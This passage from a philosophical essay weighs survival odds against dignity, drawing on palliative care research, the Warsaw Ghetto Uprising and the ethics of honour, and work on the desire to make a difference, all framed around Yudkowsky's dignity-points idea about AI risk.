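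The patients who received early palliative care had a better quality of life and less depression, and *The Case for Early Palliative Care in the Treatment of Ovarian Cancer* adds that their medical records more often stated whether they wanted resuscitation. They also lived longer. *Integration of Specialized Palliative Care with Oncological Treatment* gives these results:

| | Early palliative care | Usual care |
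|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 11.6 months | 8.9 months |
| Entered a hospice more than a week before death | 60% | 33% |

Their odds of having intravenous chemotherapy in the last two months of life were half those of the other group.

The gain in survival is less certain than the gain in comfort, because it comes from an analysis made after a small, single-site trial had ended. Some later studies also found better survival. According to *Individualized approach to palliative care integration*, the ENABLE III trial compared cancer patients who began a palliative programme soon after diagnosis with others who began at least three months later. One-year survival was 63% in the first group and 48% in the second, a difference of 0.9 bits. *Palliative care models for patients living with advanced cancer*, a narrative review, lists more studies that found better survival, but such reviews don't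 combine all the evidence systematically. Temel's two more recent trials, with 1,250 and 507 patients, don't test whether palliative care improves survival, because every patient received it. *Highlights of ASCO 2024* explains that one trial compared video appointments with in-person visits, and the other compared fewer appointments with more.

Temel's first trial randomised whether patients had palliative care appointments, not whether they were hopeful or realistic, so it doesn't prove that people live longer once they stop fighting. Patients in the palliative group were free to continue chemotherapy, and many did. They may have lived longer because somebody treated their pain and depression, or because they avoided harsh treatment near the end. The trial does show that attending to patients' comfort need not shorten their lives, so for some of them dignity and survival don't conflict.

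When a better chance of survival really does conflict with dignity, the probabilities alone can't determine which to choose. Suppose a treatment would raise a patient's chance of living six months from 10% to 15%, a gain of 0.7 bits in log-odds, but would mean spending most of that time in hospital. One patient might accept the treatment to be alive for a grandchild's birth, and another might refuse it to be at home.

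Patients also differ in how much they want to know. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, a survey, found that a quarter didn't want even a general estimate of their life expectancy, and 31% didn't want to know their risk of dying within a year. *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, a smaller survey of 90 patients, found that 88% wanted their oncologist to tell them their prognosis. How patients are told may matter as much as what they are told. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication*, a systematic review, reports that some patients felt supported by doctors who told them their prognosis, while others felt abandoned because the doctor never contacted them afterwards. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay were similarly divided about whether his prognosis helped them.

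The comparison with cancer has limits. An oncologist's forecast rests on a long record of earlier patients with the same disease, but nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI, so a pessimist about AI can't claim the same authority. The treatments in the 1998 study also didn't seem to extend patients' lives, so patients could give them up without dying sooner, but Yudkowsky was addressing people whose work might still slightly improve the odds.

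### The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising

People sometimes fight when fighting will almost certainly not save them. By April 1943, the German occupiers had deported 265,000 Jews from the Warsaw Ghetto to the Treblinka death camp. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, about 50,000 people were left, and they knew they had little chance of survival. Yad Vashem cites the historian Yisrael Gutman's estimate that about 750 of them belonged to the two armed underground groups. These fighters and the people hiding in bunkers resisted for almost a month before the Germans crushed them.

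Hardly anyone doubts that the fighters were entitled to kill the soldiers who had come for them, but explaining why is difficult. Many philosophers hold that harming an attacker is justified self-defence only if it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. This "success condition" is meant to rule out pointless bloodshed. The ethics of war has a similar condition, that a state shouldn't start a war it is unlikely to win.

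The philosopher Daniel Statman pointed out in 2008 that the condition seems to condemn the uprising. He wrote that the fighters knew they were "almost 100 percent doomed", and one of their leaders described the aim as "three lines in history". If only the chance of saving lives counts, they had no right to defend themselves against people who were murdering them.

Statman's solution is that the fighters were defending their honour. An attacker who can do as he likes with his victims treats them as objects, which threatens their honour as well as their lives. He argues that victims can't counter this threat just by privately believing in their own worth, because a person's worth depends in some real sense on how others in their society judge them. By resisting, they show the attacker, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects. Someone who finds the courage to resist therefore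 succeeds in defending their honour, and so meets the success condition, even if they die an hour later.

Statman chose the word "honour" deliberately, because he needed something that could be lost. Many people understand human dignity as a worth that everyone has and nobody can lose. If they are right, an attacker can't threaten it, so there is nothing to defend.

Statman's argument resembles Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal in that both replace an aim that will probably fail with one that is within reach. But Statman's fighters achieve their aim whatever happens to their odds of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding gave a person in the ghetto a 2% chance of living through the war and fighting gave 1%. Someone who applied Yudkowsky's unit to individuals would say that the fighters lost about one bit of dignity, which is close to the opposite of what people admire in them.

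*Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews several rabbis' objections to the revolt and to its place in Israel's national ethos.

### Whether honour can justify force

Philosophers who dispute Statman's argument mostly accept that the fighters acted rightly, but doubt that honour is the reason. Much of the debate uses a case from Helen Frowe, in which a woman can't stop a man from raping her but can break his wrist. Nearly everyone agrees that she may break it.

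Self-defence has a second requirement, necessity, which forbids doing more harm than needed. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, argues that Statman's appeal to honour can't meet this requirement without implying something cruel about victims who don't fight back. If they keep their honour, then violence wasn't needed to protect it. If they lose it, then a woman who froze, or a family that boarded the train to Treblinka without a struggle, has less honour than those who fought, and ought to feel ashamed. Hereth rejects this outright and concludes that the appeal to honour fails.

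Statman's supporters could answer that resistance protects only the honour of those who feel it is at stake. Hereth allows that some people couldn't live with themselves if they hadn't fought, but thinks too few victims are like this to justify resistance in general. That seems a weaker point than the dilemma, because a justification for the fighters doesn't have to cover people who chose differently.

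Timing causes another problem. Frowe wanted honour to justify force during an attack but not revenge the next day, so she proposed that the threat to honour depends on the physical threat and ends with it. Bowen replies in *Necessity and Liability* that the attacker has already insulted his victim's honour by the time she can strike back. Her blow would therefore restore her honour, which she could do equally well later. If the insult instead begins only when the physical harm does, a victim who can run away protects her honour by running and has no need to hurt anyone.

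Frowe also thinks the threat to honour is always less serious than the physical one. Bowen gives a counterexample in which a bigot plans to flick a woman's ear because he thinks her race makes her worth less. Here the insult is much more serious than the flick. Bowen still agrees with Frowe that defending honour can justify only limited harm. It might permit breaking an attacker's leg when the victim could have retreated, but not killing him.

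Perhaps the point of resisting is to express something. Ferzan (2018), in *Defending Honor and Beyond*, suggests that acts in defence of honour, as Frowe understands them, have expressive rather than defensive value. Bowen adds that anyone who takes this view has to show why violence expresses the victim's equal worth better than a harmless protest would. This is easier to show in the ghetto than in most places, since the Germans were about to kill the protesters.

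The fighters also had reasons besides honour. Bowen lists other grounds for harming an attacker one can't stop, including that he deserves it and that it may deter later attacks. Mordechai Anielewicz, who commanded the larger of the two groups, wrote in his last letter that "Jewish armed resistance and revenge are facts" (quoted in the Jewish Journal). Other philosophers deny that self-defence needs much chance of success to be justified. This is probably the best answer for the uprising, because it doesn't make the right to resist a murderer depend on how anybody feels about honour. Honour may still explain why people chose to use that right.

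The argument would also do little to justify a desperate act to prevent a catastrophe. Statman's fighters harmed their attackers, but honour does not justify hurting or deceiving bystanders. The earlier objections to doing so for a small gain in the odds still apply.

### Acting well, being respected and making a difference

The dispute about honour shows that people who expect to lose can still care about many things. Hereth distinguishes being worthy of respect from how others judge a person and how they treat that person. A person may also want to have personally made a difference to the result. These wishes often occur together, but each can conflict with survival in a different way.

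Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and someone is deciding how to spend a year.

| Option | Chance of survival | Gain (bits) | Who would prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give stirring speeches that change nothing | 1.0% | 0 | Someone who mainly wants respect |
| Lead a modest project | 1.2% | 0.3 | Someone who wants to do the work personally |
| Help a better team, unnoticed | 1.5% | 0.6 | Someone who wants to act well |
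| Deceive a government | 2.0% | 1.0 | Someone who counts only the odds |

The third preference assumes that acting well includes doing as much good as one honestly can. Other people might say that acting well allows them to spend the year with their children. Whatever acting well includes, a person can do it without anyone else knowing and regardless of the outcome.

Respect depends on other people. The fighters in Warsaw could hope for three lines in history because they expected the rest of the world to survive and write it. If everybody dies, nobody will read humanity's tombstone. Until then, people can still admire one another, and humanity could deserve respect even if nobody were left to give it. But anyone who wants to be admired has a reason to choose visible efforts over useful ones, like the football coach who plays for a narrower defeat.

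Yudkowsky's offer of a hundred personal dignity points for each point a person earns for humanity appeals mainly to the wish to make a difference. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) find that this wish is often not the same as benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better.

In their simplest case, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do a better job, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. She cares about what she directly causes. If she compared the outcomes instead, she would see that the child would be better off if she stood aside.

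Comparing outcomes doesn't remove the problem completely. Greaves and colleagues' next character, Jon, can join a rescue after a landslide. In a severe disaster he would save six people and 14 would still die. In a mild one he would save two and one would still die. If Jon wants to make the biggest difference he can, he will hope that the disaster is severe. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient who hopes for an illness that will shorten his life by 14 years even with treatment, rather than by one year, because treating the worse illness would restore more years.

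Someone who collected personal dignity points could end up with the same hope. In a world where survival has a 0.1% chance, a project that doubles that chance earns one bit, or a hundred personal points. In a world where survival has a 90% chance, a project that raises it to 91% earns 0.17 bits, or about 17 points. The collector would prefer the first world, although humanity is about 455 times as likely to survive in the second. This preference does no harm as long as nobody can choose their world, and Jon still does the right thing when he joins the rescue.

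The wish does change what people do once they also dislike risk. Greaves and colleagues imagine a coin toss that will leave the world with 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. One option adds 10 units either way, for a total of 20 on heads or 10 on tails. Another adds nothing on heads and slightly over 20 on tails, say 22, for a total of 10 or 22. The second option is better for the world, since both give a half chance of 10 but the second gives a half chance of 22 instead of 20. But a person who wants to be sure of having contributed may choose the first. For example, if their utility is the square root of the difference they make, the first option has an expected utility of 3.2 and the second 2.3.

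A group of such people can make choices that are certain to lead to a worse outcome. Rio and Renzo each have a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. If both choose the risky project, together they save four lives and do no harm. If both are averse enough to having saved nobody, they choose the safe project, and together they still save four lives but do the small harm twice. Researchers working on a shared danger could make the same mistake if each chooses a project that is sure to produce something, when the field would do better if they spread out over several long shots.

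Benevolent people can also fail together, for instance when each is wrong about what the other will do. Greaves and colleagues think Rio and Renzo are different because their failure comes only from concern with their own part in the result, not from a false belief. People who dislike not knowing the chances can fail in a similar way. In another example, two people can each bet on an urn with a known mix of red and black balls or on one with an unknown mix that pays slightly more. One bets on red and the other on black, so if they choose the same urn, exactly one of them will win. They save more lives if both choose the unknown urn, but each prefers the known one because it makes their own chance of helping clearer.

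Aversion to making no difference is most damaging for causes that are very likely to fail. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor named Evie who believes her $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. She still thinks that using it this way has a higher expected value than giving it to a health charity, but she will choose the charity if she wants to be fairly sure of having helped. Her wish to see a result isn't a good reason to distrust so small a probability, though she might have others.

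Yudkowsky's points partly avoid this, because people earn them for improving the odds even if humanity then dies. A person who needs to feel sure of having contributed can therefore keep working on a long shot. But the points don't help when the effect on the odds is itself uncertain. If Rio's risky project would add either four bits or none, he again has a good chance of adding nothing.

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who keep these preferences after seeing the problems want their own lives to be more meaningful. They don't condemn every such wish, but they think Jacinta is wrong to act on hers when a child's life is at stake. The same objection applies to a researcher who keeps control of a project that a colleague would run better.
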